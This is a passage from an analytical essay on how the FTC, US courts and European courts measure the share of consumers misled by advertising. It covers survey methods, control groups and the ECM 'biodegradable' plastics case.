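To find out how much this omission mattered, Preston and Richards went through nine volumes of FTC decisions from 1980 to 1984. They found 53 advertising cases with 416 allegations that an advertisement conveyed something false. They separately classified each allegation as explicit or implied, then discussed their differences. For example, the FTC objected to the message that an emergency escape mask "permits normal breathing in the event of fire". This was explicit, because the advertisement said the wearer could "breathe normally for 20 minutes". Another case involved Efficin, a painkiller that was a chemical relative of aspirin and had many of the same effects. The FTC objected that readers would expect it to lack most of aspirin's side effects. This was implied, because the closest wording in the advertisement was "contains no aspirin".

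Sixty-six of the allegations could not be classified, mostly because the complaint gave too little information. Of the other 350, 172 were explicit and 178 implied. The explicit share, 49.1 percent, is probably an underestimate, because 34 of the implied allegations only added that the seller claimed to have a reasonable basis for some other claim. Without those, explicit allegations are 54 percent of the total. So in about half of the FTC's work, the literal words were false, and the question of whether readers misunderstood the advertisement does not arise.

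The "significant minority" rule matters most for text that is literally true but that some people misread, such as the word "biodegradable" or the statement about Efficin. These cases belong in row B, where Preston and Richards acknowledged that their count did not refute the industry's argument. They argued separately that miscomprehension in row B is the evidence of deception. In the 1974 Sun Oil case, Preston had shown people statements that did not follow logically from the company's advertising and asked whether they accurately restated it. The Commission used people's mistakes as evidence that the advertising conveyed those messages. The Jacoby team had modeled its method on an earlier study by Preston and a colleague, Scharbach, so the industry was treating as an excuse the same kind of result that the FTC had treated as proof.

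Precedent does not settle whether the practice was fair, and the industry could still blame readers for the mistakes. Preston and Richards replied that the mistakes are not random. They separated errors that would have helped the advertiser from errors that would have hurt it in one of Preston's experiments, which had an overall error rate of 29.2 percent, close to Jacoby's. The rate was 65 percent for helpful errors and 20 percent for harmful ones. One advertisement said that doctors recommended rest, fluids and aspirin for colds and flu, and 87 percent of the participants thought it had said Bayer aspirin. In the Sun Oil survey, the rates were 67 percent for helpful errors and 12 percent for harmful ones.

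These figures exaggerate the difference somewhat. The statements that favored the advertiser included all the illogical inferences, which are harder to spot than plain restatements, so part of the gap may be due to difficulty. Preston and Scharbach's study is better evidence because it kept the message the same and changed its form. College students accepted illogical inferences 63 percent of the time when they read the message in an advertisement, but 49 percent of the time in a news story, 51 percent in a business memo and 54 percent in a personal letter. People expect advertisements to make favorable claims and fill them in when they are missing. An advertiser who knows this can leave out a false claim and let readers infer it.

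### Avoidable misreadings

Preston and Richards did not insist on zero misreadings either. They separated misreadings that an editor could remove from those that would remain even with the simplest possible wording. When Sun Oil's lawyer asked Preston whether an advertisement consisting only of the name "RCA" could convey something beyond the name, he said yes, because nobody can rule that out, even though the wording could not be simpler. By contrast, Sun Oil said that its blended gasolines had "260 Action", a reference to its high-octane Sunoco 260. Readers could take this to mean that the blends contained some 260, which was true, or that they performed like 260, which was false. A copywriter could have avoided the false reading by saying only that the blends contained some 260.

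A short addition can sometimes correct a misleading claim. The FTC had ordered Beneficial, a lender, not to advertise an "instant tax refund". After Beneficial appealed, the FTC let it keep the phrase as long as it added "loan" and disclosed that the loan had nothing to do with the customer's refund.

They proposed subtracting only the misreadings that no rewriting could prevent. They suggested that this share was far below 30 percent and probably below the figures in recent FTC cases, but they had no measurement of it. They could not get one from the Jacoby study, because the researchers had agreed with their sponsors to keep the commercials and test statements confidential. The magazine study lends some support to the idea that better writing helps, since Jacoby and Hoyer found, according to the publisher's description, that some communications were much more successful than others.

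### Craswell's question: is there a better wording?

Richard Craswell, a law professor, came to a similar question from economics. He published his account of deceptive advertising in 1985 and restated its central argument in *Taking Information Seriously* (Craswell 2006). He argued that one phrase can tell some readers something true and useful while it tells others something false. He was objecting to lawyers' tendency to treat information as separate pieces, each true or false, so that a regulator can remove the false pieces and leave the rest. Banning a phrase that has both effects deprives the first group of useful information. Adding a warning may keep the useful part, but readers have limited attention, and each new warning makes the others less effective. A badly worded warning can also create a new misunderstanding.

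Like Bailey and Pertschuk, Craswell described the FTC as requiring a smaller misled share when the harm is greater. He added a comparison between the advertisement as it ran and an improved version. If 40 percent of people misread the original and 30 percent misread the best rewrite, the advertiser could have prevented 10 percentage points of the misreading. Preston and Richards attributed the same subtraction to the industry, but Craswell's 30 percent comes from testing a version of the same advertisement, not from averaging over sixty unrelated television excerpts.

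An example with invented figures shows why he thought counting misled people was not enough. An allergy pill causes less drowsiness than older pills but still makes some people sleepy. Of 100 people who read "non-drowsy" on the box, 15 conclude that it can never make them sleepy. Suppose each of those 15 loses $10 because of the false belief, and that without any claim on the box, 40 people would not learn that the pill suits them better and would lose $5 each.

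| What the box says | Think it never causes drowsiness | Think it is as bad as older pills | Miss useful information | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Non-drowsy" | 15 | 0 | 0 | $150 |
| "Non-drowsy", plus "May cause drowsiness" | 5 | 12 | 0 | $170 |
| "Less drowsy than older allergy pills" | 6 | 4 | 0 | $100 |
| No claim | 0 | 0 | 40 | $200 |

The warning reduces the number of people with the original misreading from 15 to 5, but it frightens 12 others away from a pill that would suit them, so the total loss goes up. A regulator who looked only at the original misreading would still prefer the warning to the original label. Removing the claim misleads nobody but is the worst option. The rewrite is the best, even though it leaves slightly more people with the original misreading than the warning does.

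The ranking depends on the dollar figures. If the people who think the pill can never make them sleepy take it and then drive, and their expected loss is $50 instead of $10, the totals become $750, $370, $340 and $200, and removing the claim becomes the best choice. Surveys can supply the head counts in such a table but hardly ever the losses, so two regulators with the same survey could reach opposite conclusions by assuming different losses. The total also doesn't show who bears the losses. The 15 people who misread the original label do not share in the other readers' gains, and a regulator who thinks the law exists to protect people from sellers may not accept that trade.

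Craswell's evidence that the Commission already reasons this way is suggestive but thin. In *Cliffdale*, it prohibited a claim that a device for cars gave "significant" fuel savings. The device was unlikely to produce more than a very small improvement, and then only in extremely old cars. Two years later, in a case against Figgie International, it allowed a claim that heat detectors offered a "significant" increase in safety over smoke detectors alone, although an expert called the extra protection "marginal at best". Craswell explains the difference by what consumers would have lost without each claim. The Commission itself said in the second case that some consumers would consider even a little more protection from fire significant, which could also mean simply that the claim was true for them. Commissioner Bailey would have required the company to explain how small the benefit was.

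Officials have also rejected the argument outright. In its 1984 decision on International Harvester, the Commission wrote that deception "never offers increased efficiency or other countervailing benefits that must be considered". George Douglas, who had supported the 1983 majority, wrote with Neil Averitt in 1985 that the Commission prohibited conduct it found deceptive without weighing the injury against the value of the information to everyone else. Craswell answered that courts do not weigh costs and benefits after finding someone negligent either, because they have already weighed them in deciding what negligence is. He thought the same was true of deception.

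The analogy is sound in theory, but it does not show that the Commission actually weighs costs against benefits. Congress wrote a cost-benefit test into the law on unfair practices, a separate ground for FTC action, and Beales has written that the agency's lawyers sometimes prefer to allege deception, hoping to avoid that test. They would have little reason to do so if deception already involved the same analysis. The Commission balances more openly when it does not know whether a claim is true. In 1984 it defended Kellogg's claims about a high-fiber diet and cancer risk, reasoning that if the claims were false, people would lose only a better-tasting cereal or a little money.

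### The "up to 47%" test

*Effects of a Bristol Windows Advertisement with an “Up To” Savings Claim* (Hastak and Murphy, 2012), a study for the FTC, shows how hard Craswell's comparison can be in practice. It tested an advertisement that said the company's windows were "proven to save up to 47%" on heating and cooling bills. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *What Is the FTC Up To* (2012), each participant saw one of three versions: the original, one without the words "up to", and the original with a prominent footnote that the average owner saved about 25 percent.

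According to the consumer website Mouse Print, 58 percent of people who saw the plain claim answered "47 percent" when asked how much they would save. The share was 46 percent among those who saw "up to" and 37 percent among those who saw both "up to" and the footnote. The nine-point drop with the footnote suggests a better wording but could be chance, since only a little over 350 people took part, or about 120 per version if the groups were equal. Some people may also have said "47 percent" as shorthand for "up to 47 percent".

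On another question the wording made almost no difference, with 22 to 28 percent of participants in each version thinking that all or almost all customers would save 47 percent. Beales concluded that the FTC had failed to find a less misleading way to convey the information, and that people about to spend thousands of dollars on windows would read more carefully than people earning $5 for a mall survey. The FTC nevertheless wrote to window makers that, by his account, "up to" claims were acceptable only if all or almost all buyers could get the maximum.

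Beales is right that the test does not identify a good replacement. But he treats the 22 to 28 percent as the unavoidable error that accompanies any message, and the study cannot show that, because all three versions contained the number 47. To learn whether the number itself caused the belief, the researchers would have needed to test a version without it, such as one that gave only the 25 percent average.

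### What survived: subtracting the beliefs that the claim did not cause

The industry's argument was partly right. People hold false beliefs before they see an advertisement, and they make mistakes when answering questions, so a false answer doesn't always come from the advertisement. Researchers can correct for this by measuring those errors for the belief in dispute instead of assuming an average error rate. Russo and colleagues proposed a procedure like this, under which an advertisement is misleading if people who have seen it hold more false beliefs than a comparison group. In litigation, the comparison group became the control group, which sees a version of the advertisement without the disputed claim.

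The net misled share is the share of the test group that holds the false belief minus the share of the control group that does. Suppose again that 40 percent of the people who see an advertisement give the false answer. If 12 percent of the control group also give it, the net misled share is 28 percent. If 35 percent do, it is 5 percent, and the advertisement has caused little of the false belief. The industry's flat deduction would give 10 percent in both cases, which is too lenient on the first advertiser and too hard on the second.

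Russo and colleagues recognized that simply subtracting a control group's false beliefs misses advertisements that exploit beliefs people already hold. Of ten allegedly misleading advertisements they tested, two were "incrementally" misleading, meaning that they added to people's false beliefs, and four others were "exploitively" misleading, meaning that they took advantage of existing ones. In the *Benrus* case, a control group would have shared the belief that watch prices did not vary, and the company's inflated price tickets would have worked best on the people who held it.

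## 1984 to 2024: measuring the misled with surveys

The FTC decides many cases without a survey. Its rule for when it needs one comes from its 1984 decision against Thompson Medical, the maker of Aspercreme. Michael Chappell, the administrative law judge in the ECM case, reviewed that rule and the decisions that refined it in an opinion that the FTC (2015) published. Both sides in the case paid for surveys about the word "biodegradable", and Chappell and the commissioners drew opposite conclusions from them.

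### Reading the advertisement first

The commissioners begin with a "facial analysis", reading or watching the advertisement themselves. They consider the whole document, how its phrases are placed together, the kind of claim and the kind of purchase. If they can "conclude with confidence" that a reasonable reader could take the alleged claim from the advertisement, they need no outside evidence. Otherwise, they will find that the advertisement makes the claim only if outside evidence shows that the reading is reasonable. That evidence can be a survey, an expert's opinion, research on how consumers behave, or the way people ordinarily use the words.

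In the Thompson Medical case, the commissioners consulted a dictionary that defined aspirin by its chemical content, and so concluded that consumers would not take "aspirin" to mean pain relievers in general. They added in a footnote that a dictionary can be a worse guide than a survey when the context gives a word an unusual sense, such as in an advertisement offering a car for "two thousand five hundred bananas".

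If either side offers a survey, the commissioners have to consider it, even if the advertisement seems clear to them. They also may not "inject novel meanings into ads", as they put it in a 1983 decision against Bristol-Myers, and then condemn the seller for lacking proof of those meanings.

This procedure works well for a claim that nearly everyone reads the same way. It works less well for a minority reading, because a commissioner who studies an advertisement learns mainly how she reads it herself. She may imagine other readings, but she can't tell whether 2% or 20% of people share them.

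In 1991 the FTC ruled that advertisements for Kraft Singles implied that a slice had as much calcium as five ounces of milk. Kraft argued that the Commission should need outside evidence for every implied claim, but the Seventh Circuit disagreed in 1992 and let the commissioners rely on their own reading. Kraft also argued that free speech protections required the court to review the findings afresh. The court refused because the Commission has more experience with deceptive advertising than courts do. The appeals courts in the POM and ECM cases later took the same position. A seller who loses before the Commission therefore has little chance of persuading a court that the advertisement meant something else.

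The Commission had a survey in the Kraft case anyway. David Stewart, a marketing professor who testified for the FTC, had shown people an advertisement and asked whether it said or suggested anything about the calcium in a slice compared with five ounces of milk. He asked about the advertisement's message, not how much calcium people thought the cheese contained. Two decades later Stewart testified for ECM, and Chappell faulted the FTC's survey in that case for asking about people's beliefs instead of the message.

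### How the courts came to say "at least a significant minority"

The 1983 policy statement called a practice deceptive if it misleads a significant minority of reasonable consumers. In its 2005 decision against Telebrands, the Commission used the same phrase in deciding what an advertisement claims, a step that comes before deciding whether it misleads. It held that an advertisement makes an implied claim if "at least a significant minority of reasonable consumers" are likely to take the claim from it. Shares between 10.5 and 17.3 percent were enough to show that Telebrands had communicated the disputed claims. The Fourth Circuit upheld the decision in 2006.

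The Commission repeated the phrase in 2013, when it found that advertising by POM Wonderful, a pomegranate juice seller, conveyed that the company's products were clinically proven to work against disease. The D.C. Circuit used it in 2015 to describe how the Commission decides what an advertisement means, and the First Circuit did the same in 2016 in another FTC case, *Fanning*. Stranch quoted both courts in the ECM ruling. By then "at least a significant minority", which began as one sentence in a footnote, had become the standard wording.

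Because the standard is "at least a significant minority," the FTC does not have to show what most people thought. It first asks what claims an advertisement conveys, then whether they are false or unsupported, and finally whether they matter to buyers. Moving the phrase to the first step also changed whom the surveys count, since a viewer who notices a claim now counts whether or not they believe it.

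None of this produced a fixed threshold. In support of the Commission, Stranch cited the Telebrands range and Judge Edwards's remark about "15% (or 10%)" in *Firestone*, but did not explain why such shares are large enough. In *Consumers, Plastic, and What It Means To Be "Biodegradable"*, Shahrasbi (2019) points to a 1999 decision against Novartis in which the Commission considered 30 to 45 percent more than a significant minority. She notes that a reading is not reasonable merely because a significant minority holds it. In practice, the Commission has been willing to rely on shares above 10 percent and has treated shares above 30 percent as comfortably sufficient.

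### How a copy test works

In the usual kind of survey, called a copy test, researchers show people an advertisement and ask what message they took from it. In the Thompson Medical case, the Commission said that a sound survey draws a valid sample from the right population, asks suitable questions in ways that minimize bias, and analyzes the answers correctly. The survey does not have to be perfect, but flaws reduce the weight the Commission gives it, and a fundamentally unsound method makes it worthless as evidence.

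Researchers start by deciding who the audience is. For his ECM survey, Stewart chose American adults who said they had a general understanding of the word "biodegradable", reasoning that others would only be guessing. He also excluded people who worked in the waste industry because they knew too much. This screening is sensible for learning what the word means to people who use it, but it may change the misled share, because a person who barely knows the word can still see it on a bag and form a belief.

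Then they draw a sample. Stewart interviewed 400 people because precision improves little beyond 384. By the standard formula, if half of a large population holds a belief, a random sample of 384 will estimate that share to within 5 percentage points 95 percent of the time. If one person in ten holds the belief, a sample of 400 has a margin of error of about 3 points, which matters when the Commission relies on a figure like 10.5 percent.

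The researchers divide the sample at random into a test group and a control group. In the Telebrands test, participants watched the advertisement twice. Interviewers usually start with open questions, such as what point the advertisement was making, and let people answer in their own words. Closed questions, which offer a list of answers, come later because people who have seen the list might repeat it. The Commission found answers to open questions useful in a 1994 case about whether advertisements for Stouffer's Lean Cuisine implied that the meals were low in sodium.

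Coders then sort the open answers into categories. They should not know who is paying for the survey or what result the client wants. Stewart used two coders, who worked separately and then discussed their disagreements.

The last step, calculating the net misled share, makes the result less precise because both groups have sampling error. If 30 percent of 150 people in the test group and 15 percent of 150 people in the control group give the false answer, the net misled share is 15 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 6 to 24. If the Commission's threshold were 10 percent, this survey could not show whether the advertisement was above or below it.

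The wording of the questions can matter more than the size of the sample. At the trial, the FTC's lawyers used three surveys to argue that people take "biodegradable" to mean that plastic will break down completely within a year. The American Plastics Council commissioned a telephone survey in 2006, the survey firm Synovate conducted one online in 2010 for the company EcoLogic, and Shane Frederick, a marketing professor at Yale, ran the third for the case. The table also includes ECM's survey, by Stewart.

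| Survey | What people answered | Share giving a year or less |
|---|---|---|
| Plastics Council | The maximum time a package labeled "biodegradable" should take to decompose, from a list of six periods | 60% |
| Synovate | A reasonable time for a "biodegradable" plastic package to decompose in a landfill, from a list of six periods | 25% (less than a year) |
| Frederick | How long they thought a plastic package labeled "biodegradable" will take to biodegrade, in their own words | 31% |
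| Frederick | How long a plastic package labeled "biodegradable" will take to decompose, in their own words | 44% |
| Frederick | Their best estimate for a plastic bag, from a picture that included ECM's logo | 20% |
| Frederick | The same, with a note in the question that the bag "bears the symbol 'ECM biodegradable'" | 38% |
| Stewart | How long "something" biodegradable would take to decompose or decay, in their own words | 33% of those who gave a time, about 17% of everyone |

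The list of answers explains much of the Plastics Council's figure. Four of the six periods were a year or less, so people choosing at random would have picked one of them two-thirds of the time. The Synovate survey's list favored longer periods, with only one under a year and several lasting decades. Frederick himself criticized both questions, because words like "should" and "reasonable" prompt people to say what they would like to happen.

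His own two questions about the bag differ only in the note about the symbol, which nearly doubled the share, probably because some people had not noticed the symbol in the picture. The lower figure may be closer to what happens in a shop, where nobody points out the symbol.

### Two surveys of one word

Frederick used Google Consumer Surveys, a service that shows a question to people who are trying to read something on a website and makes them answer or pay before they can continue. Each person answered one question. Frederick wrote 60 different questions and collected nearly 29,000 responses. Some people estimated how long a product with a "biodegradable" label would take to decompose, and others did the same for a product without one. The second group served as a control group. These are the figures on which the Commission and the appeals court eventually relied:

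| Product | Expect full decomposition within five years, no label | The same, with a "biodegradable" label | Net misled share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plastic bottle | 13% | 44% to 49% | 31 to 36 points |
| Food container | 16% | 44% | 28 points |
| Plastic bag | 21% | 41% | 20 points |

Chappell had rejected the survey entirely. He doubted that people who wanted to get past a pop-up would think about their answers. Frederick had counted replies such as "ten seconds", "one nanosecond" and "never". The FTC's lawyers pointed out that people generally took more than 20 seconds to answer, but Chappell thought some respondents might have been on the phone or working in another window.

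The control group answers much of this objection. If the same share of people in both groups typed nonsense, their answers would add the same amount to both results and cancel out when one was subtracted from the other. They would also make the label look less misleading than it was. If a tenth of each group answered at random, the survey would find only nine-tenths of the label's real effect. Chappell's objection had more force against the one-year figures he was considering, which were raw shares with no control group subtracted.

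Chappell also objected to the questions. Frederick had asked how long a labeled product would take to decompose, which assumes that the label conveys something about time. Chappell thought researchers should first ask whether it did, as Stewart had done for Kraft. This is his best criticism, and a control group answers only part of it. The rise from 13 percent to at least 44 percent shows that the label changed people's estimates, but not that people shopping for a bottled drink would have thought about decomposition times if nobody had asked.

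The sample was a problem too. Frederick did not know which websites had carried his questions, and he asked nothing to establish who was answering. Google guessed people's age and sex from their browsing, and according to the Pew Research Center it had no such information for 30 to 40 percent of users. Chappell also saw evidence that Frederick had chosen the method partly because it was cheap. His flat fee was $40,000, and he spent about $7,400 on the survey and assistants, while Stewart's survey cost $37,500.

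The FTC's lawyers replied that the three surveys confirmed one another despite their flaws, since they used different methods and all found that many people expected decomposition within a year. Frederick estimated the share at 35 percent. Chappell answered that what the surveys had in common was "a lack of validity", and that 25 percent and 60 percent were not similar results anyway. He was right that three bad surveys do not together produce a good estimate. But the legal test requires only that the share be above some fairly low level. The Synovate survey helps the FTC a little here, because a quarter of the people chose the shortest period from a list weighted toward long ones. It had no control group, however, so nobody can tell how many of them would have said the same about unlabeled plastic.

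After the decision, the law firm Kelley Drye told clients in *Administrative Law Judge Rejects FTC's Claim* that "all surveys are not created equal" and advised them to design surveys to meet the standards of the proceeding where they might need them. Eight months later the commissioners accepted Frederick's survey.

### One survey, several misled shares

A central dispute about Frederick's survey was how to count people who gave no time. He included only answers with a number and a unit, such as "3 months", and dropped answers such as "it depends" and "I don't know", which removed about 8,000 of the 29,000 responses. For one question about the plastic bag, he counted 176 answers and left out 66. He reported that 38 percent expected the bag to decompose within a year, but among all 242 respondents the figure was about 28 percent.

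Frederick argued that the people he left out probably held the same views as everyone else. Chappell found this illogical, because people who say they don't know how long something takes are saying they have no view. The Commission agreed with Frederick but also recalculated his results on the assumption least favorable to the FTC, treating every unclear answer as an expectation of more than five years. The table above uses the recalculated figures, which is one reason to take them seriously.

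Stewart's survey had the same problem. His interviewers called 400 people on landline telephones and asked how quickly they thought something biodegradable would break down. Only about 144 people answered with a number and a unit of time, and about 92 of them said five years or less. Those 92 were 64 percent of the people who gave a time, but 23 percent of all 400.

The count of 92 was also open to dispute, because interpreting vague answers takes judgment. The commissioners read the answers and counted 119 people (30 percent of the sample) who expected five years or less. Frederick read them too and counted 138 (35 percent), so the highest count was one and a half times the lowest.

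The misled share is a fraction of the whole audience, so 23 percent is the more useful figure. Using 64 percent would assume that the other 256 people had the same expectations but did not state them. Many of them gave a different answer, and 39 percent of everyone surveyed said, correctly, that the time depends on the material or type of product. But 23 percent is a minimum, because some of those who said "it depends" might have given a short period if the interviewer had asked about a plastic bag.

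Chappell drew the opposite conclusion from the same interviews. Before mentioning time, the interviewers asked what "biodegradable" meant. Most people said something about breaking down or decomposing, and no one said it meant complete breakdown into elements found in nature within a year of customary disposal. He gave this considerable weight, but it is weak evidence, because hardly anyone would volunteer such a detailed definition even if they believed all of it. When the interviewers asked the same people how long decomposition takes, about 68 gave a year or less, by the FTC lawyers' count. That is 17 percent of the sample, the top of the range the Commission had accepted in *Telebrands*.

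The FTC's lawyers criticized Stewart's sample as well. About 40 percent of households had no landline, some 4,000 people hung up or declined to take part, and 58 percent of participants were 50 or older. Chappell thought these problems mattered less than the flaws in Frederick's sample, since Stewart at least knew his respondents' ages.

### What the commissioners and the court made of it

The commissioners reversed Chappell in October 2015 and found that the word "biodegradable" implied complete decomposition within five years. The change from one year to five made the case easier to prove, because everyone who expects decomposition within one year also expects it within five. ECM complained that it had not had fair warning. Stranch answered that the FTC's lawyers had said before, during and after the trial that they meant a period "close to one year, or at least within 5 years".

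Commissioner Maureen Ohlhausen partly dissented. According to Shahrasbi, she called the five-year line arbitrary and the FTC's evidence unreliable. She also argued that the majority had let the "significant minority" test "swallow" the average listener and the typical buyer, who appear in the main text of the 1983 letter, and that the Commission had never relied on a significant minority alone to find a reading reasonable. The Commission's 1952 *Rhodes* decision, which called 9 percent sufficient by itself, seems to contradict her, but it dates from a time when the test did not require readers to be reasonable. Her objection is strongest in a case like ECM's, where the advertisement gives no time period and the surveys have to supply both the false reading and the evidence that it is reasonable.

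On appeal, ECM criticized Frederick's survey and praised Stewart's. Stranch held that the Commission had convincingly answered the criticisms of Frederick's survey, and that they did not matter in any case because Stewart's 23 percent figure was enough by itself and ECM did not dispute it.

This is hard to fault legally, since a court asks only whether a reasonable mind could accept the evidence, but Stewart's figure is the weaker measurement of the two. He asked about "something" biodegradable, which could be an apple core, and had no control group. Someone who expects an apple core to decay within five years has not necessarily been misled by a label on a plastic bag. Frederick's sample was worse, but he asked about plastic products with and without the label, which is much closer to what the court had to decide.

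Shahrasbi criticizes the Commission and the court for relying on questionable surveys, and she argues that researchers should find out what people believed before they saw the label. A control group measures those prior beliefs for the group as a whole, so Frederick's design already partly met her objection. She also proposes that companies label products with the result of one standard laboratory test. That would make the labels easier to compare, but the FTC would still have to find out what shoppers thought the results meant.

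ECM also argued that it was unreasonable to expect decomposition in five years. Stranch replied that scientific accuracy is not the test, relying partly on the Thompson Medical decision, in which the Commission had reasoned that average consumers might not understand a statement "as would a scientist". The experts largely agreed with ECM that hardly anything decomposes that fast in a landfill, and one estimated that ECM's plastic would take 30 to 100 years. This helped ECM very little, because the longer the plastic took to biodegrade, the more the label misled people who expected it to take five years.

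ECM argued that the order amounted to a ban on the word "biodegradable", since none of its products could meet the five-year standard. The court disagreed, because ECM could still use the word if it disclosed how fast or how far the plastic breaks down and, where relevant, that the plastic will not break down in an ordinary landfill. ECM offered a disclaimer that no scientific test establishes the rate of complete biodegradation, but the Commission rejected it as too vague to correct the false reading.

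### "Greater than a year" and "up to"

ECM had already tried to solve the problem by rewording its claim. After the FTC's 2012 guides adopted the one-year limit for unqualified claims, the company added an asterisk and a note that its plastics would biodegrade "in some period greater than a year". The note was accurate but vague, since the period could be as long as 30 years.

Chappell thought it arguably absurd to suggest that reasonable people would take "greater than a year" to mean less than a year. The commissioners found the note deceptive for a slightly different reason. They said mentioning one year has an "anchoring effect", meaning people start from the number they see and do not move far from it, so readers would expect the plastic to take only a little longer than a year. In Frederick's survey, 54 percent of the people who gave a time for this wording expected less than five years.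 In Stewart's, 24 percent of respondents inferred one year. ECM did not appeal this finding.

"Up to" claims with large numbers create a similar problem. "Greater than a year" gives a minimum and "up to 47%" gives a maximum, but some readers treat either number as the result to expect. In the FTC's 2012 window study, the share of people who expected nearly all customers to save 47 percent was above the Telebrands range, whether or not the claim included "up to". But every version of the claim in that study included the number, whereas some of Frederick's respondents in the ECM case considered a product with no label at all.

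The same question came up in October 2024, when the ride-hailing company Lyft agreed to pay $2.1 million to settle a federal complaint about its advertisements to drivers. Some of the advertisements said that drivers could earn "up to" a certain amount an hour. The government alleged that these amounts reflected what the top fifth of drivers earned, and that Lyft did not say so. The advertisements were literally true of some drivers, but the government's case depended on reading them to mean that an ordinary driver could expect to earn that much. Because Lyft settled, no judge ruled on the two readings. Under the 1983 policy both could be reasonable, and the false one would be enough to make the advertisements misleading if a significant minority of prospective drivers held it.

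## Since 1998: courts that count readers differently or not at all

A European court would have asked what the average driver would take the Lyft advertisements to promise. A minority who read them differently would probably not have decided the case. Australian courts take another approach, and so do American courts when the FTC is not a party.

### Six-grain eggs

The standard wording of the European test comes from a case about a German egg carton. Gut Springenheide sold its eggs as "six-grain - 10 fresh eggs" and put a slip of paper in each pack praising the feed's effect on their quality. The company said the six cereals made up 60 percent of the feed. In 1989 the food inspection office in Steinfurt told the company to remove the name and the slip, and the following year it fined the director. An appeal court sided with the office because it thought the pack was likely to mislead a significant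 proportion of consumers into believing that the hens ate only the six cereals and that the eggs had special characteristics.

The company objected that the appeal court had no expert opinion showing that anyone was misled. Germany's Federal Administrative Court then asked the European Union's highest court whether to find out what shoppers actually expected, with a survey if necessary, or to apply a legal concept of a purchaser regardless of what real shoppers thought. If real expectations mattered, it also asked whether to protect the informed shopper or the casual one, and whether it could state the required share of shoppers as a percentage.

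The Court of Justice (1998) held that a national court must ask what an average consumer would presumably expect, meaning someone "reasonably well-informed and reasonably observant and circumspect". It noted that it had decided earlier cases this way without commissioning a survey, and said that national courts should generally be able to do the same.

But the judges still let a national court that has particular difficulty with a case order a survey for guidance. Since no European rule set the percentage of misled consumers that would justify a ban, the court could also set it under its own law. The judges did not explain how a percentage of real shoppers relates to the expectations of one imaginary shopper, and they left the German courts to decide the egg case.

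Suppose 70 of 100 buyers think the hens eat the six grains among other things, and 30 think the hens eat nothing else. Under the FTC's rule, those 30 would almost certainly be enough to make the claim deceptive. A judge who has to decide what the average buyer believes must choose one reading, because the two can't be averaged. If she chooses the majority's, the other 30 buyers don't affect the outcome.

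The European Parliament and Council's *Unfair Commercial Practices Directive* (2005) made the average consumer the benchmark for unfair selling throughout the EU. Recital 18 of the preamble says that the test "is not a statistical test" and that national courts and authorities have to use their own judgment to determine the average consumer's typical reaction.

Legislators did provide for some minorities. When a seller aims at a particular group, such as children, the court considers the average member of that group. It does the same when age, infirmity or credulity makes some people especially susceptible, if the practice is likely to distort only their behavior and the seller could reasonably have foreseen it. These rules keep a little of the old American concern for the credulous, but they don't protect people scattered through the general public who understand a word differently, like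 the shoppers who expected ECM's plastic to decay within five years.

Sosnitza (2012), in *Commercial Practices, Misleading*, explains that the legal test is how a notional person can be expected to understand an advertisement, so a survey result is only one of several things a court may consider. If the court thinks the average consumer would not be misled, it will not act, even if a small minority really was misled. He describes this as a balance in which the free movement of goods and the advertiser's freedom of expression outweigh protecting that minority.

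In 2019 an English judge ruled that the Advertising Standards Authority, the country's advertising regulator, could consider empirical research when deciding what the average consumer knows, according to the law reporters ICLR (2019). The dispute was about whether broadband companies could call a service "fibre" when copper wire carried the signal on the last stretch to the home.

### The German count and what remains of it

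German courts had asked what an advertisement actually led people to believe, and they would ban it if it was likely to mislead a "not entirely insignificant" part of its audience. They assumed a hasty and uncritical reader. Judges usually relied on their own experience to decide what such a reader would think, but when they ordered a survey, finding that 10 to 15 percent of people were misled was often enough for a ban.

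This could make the law very strict. In 1961 the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, banned a radio commercial for egg noodles that opened with a hen clucking. According to Beater's *Wettbewerbsrecht* (2025), the court reasoned that the sound made listeners think of a freshly laid egg, while the manufacturer used dried egg. The lower court had distinguished the cackle of a hen that has just laid from ordinary clucking.

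German critics disliked the implied picture of the public. One wrote in *Consumer information in the case law of the European Court of Justice* that it showed a "helpless, debilitated, immature creature" unlike real German consumers. Others objected to the low threshold itself, because when a court bans a true statement that 10 percent misunderstand, the other 90 percent lose the information.

The Federal Court of Justice changed its approach in 1999 in a case about a carpet brochure. The first three pages advertised hand-knotted oriental carpets. The fourth offered machine-made carpets with Persian patterns, and only the small print and the overall presentation made the difference clear. The court reasoned that people leaf through a brochure quickly but pay more attention once they are interested in something as expensive and durable as a carpet. In its view, an interested buyer of average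 knowledge would read the small print, and the mistakes of hasty or uninterested readers had to count for less.

Today, according to Beater, German judges decide from their own knowledge in the great majority of cases. They are most confident about everyday goods that they buy themselves. Courts that regularly hear competition cases may also decide how specialists in a trade understand an advertisement. Relying on judges' own knowledge saves money, but a judge who has never worked in a trade may not notice when her experience has misled her about its vocabulary.

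Austria applies the same directive and has kept a numerical threshold. Its Supreme Court, the OGH (2018), holds that a misled share of more than a quarter justifies a ban, if the survey asked people what a term meant without suggesting answers. That condition matters because a more pointed question can nearly double the share, as the "Cashmora" sweater surveys showed. The court adopted the rule in 2016 and applied it again in 2018 to shares of 32 and 39 percent. The rule leaves open whether 20 percent would be too few.

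### A loan, an insurance policy and the limits of reason

In 2024 the Court of Justice had to decide whether the law's average consumer makes the predictable mistakes that even reasonably careful people make. The Italian lender Compass Banca had been giving borrowers an insurance contract to sign at the same time as their loan. The insurance covered risks unrelated to the loan, and borrowers could refuse it, but the Italian competition authority found that consumers widely thought the two were inseparable. The authority wanted the bank to leave seven days between the signatures. The bank offered other commitments instead, and in 2019 the authority fined it €4.7 million.

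The bank appealed, and Italy's Council of State asked the Court of Justice whether the average consumer was still "homo economicus", the perfectly rational buyer of economic theory. Hinrichs and De Hert (2025), in *Case C-646/22 Compass Banca*, point out that the judges did not use the term in their reasoning. The judges held that cognitive biases can impair an average consumer's decisions. But the risk of a bias does not make a practice unfair unless it is shown that, in the particular situation, the practice would materially distort the behavior of a person who is reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect.

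According to the summary in IPPT's *CJEU* (2025), offering the loan and the insurance together is not always unfair. But once an authority has established that a practice is unfair, it may impose a cooling-off period, unless a less restrictive measure would work equally well. The Italian courts still had to decide whether the bank had misled people.

The ruling did not say how common a bias must be before the average consumer has it. If a third of borrowers think they have to buy the insurance, a court could treat that as a normal human error or as the mistake of a minority. Hinrichs and De Hert expect national courts to diverge and read the Court's wording as setting a rather high threshold.

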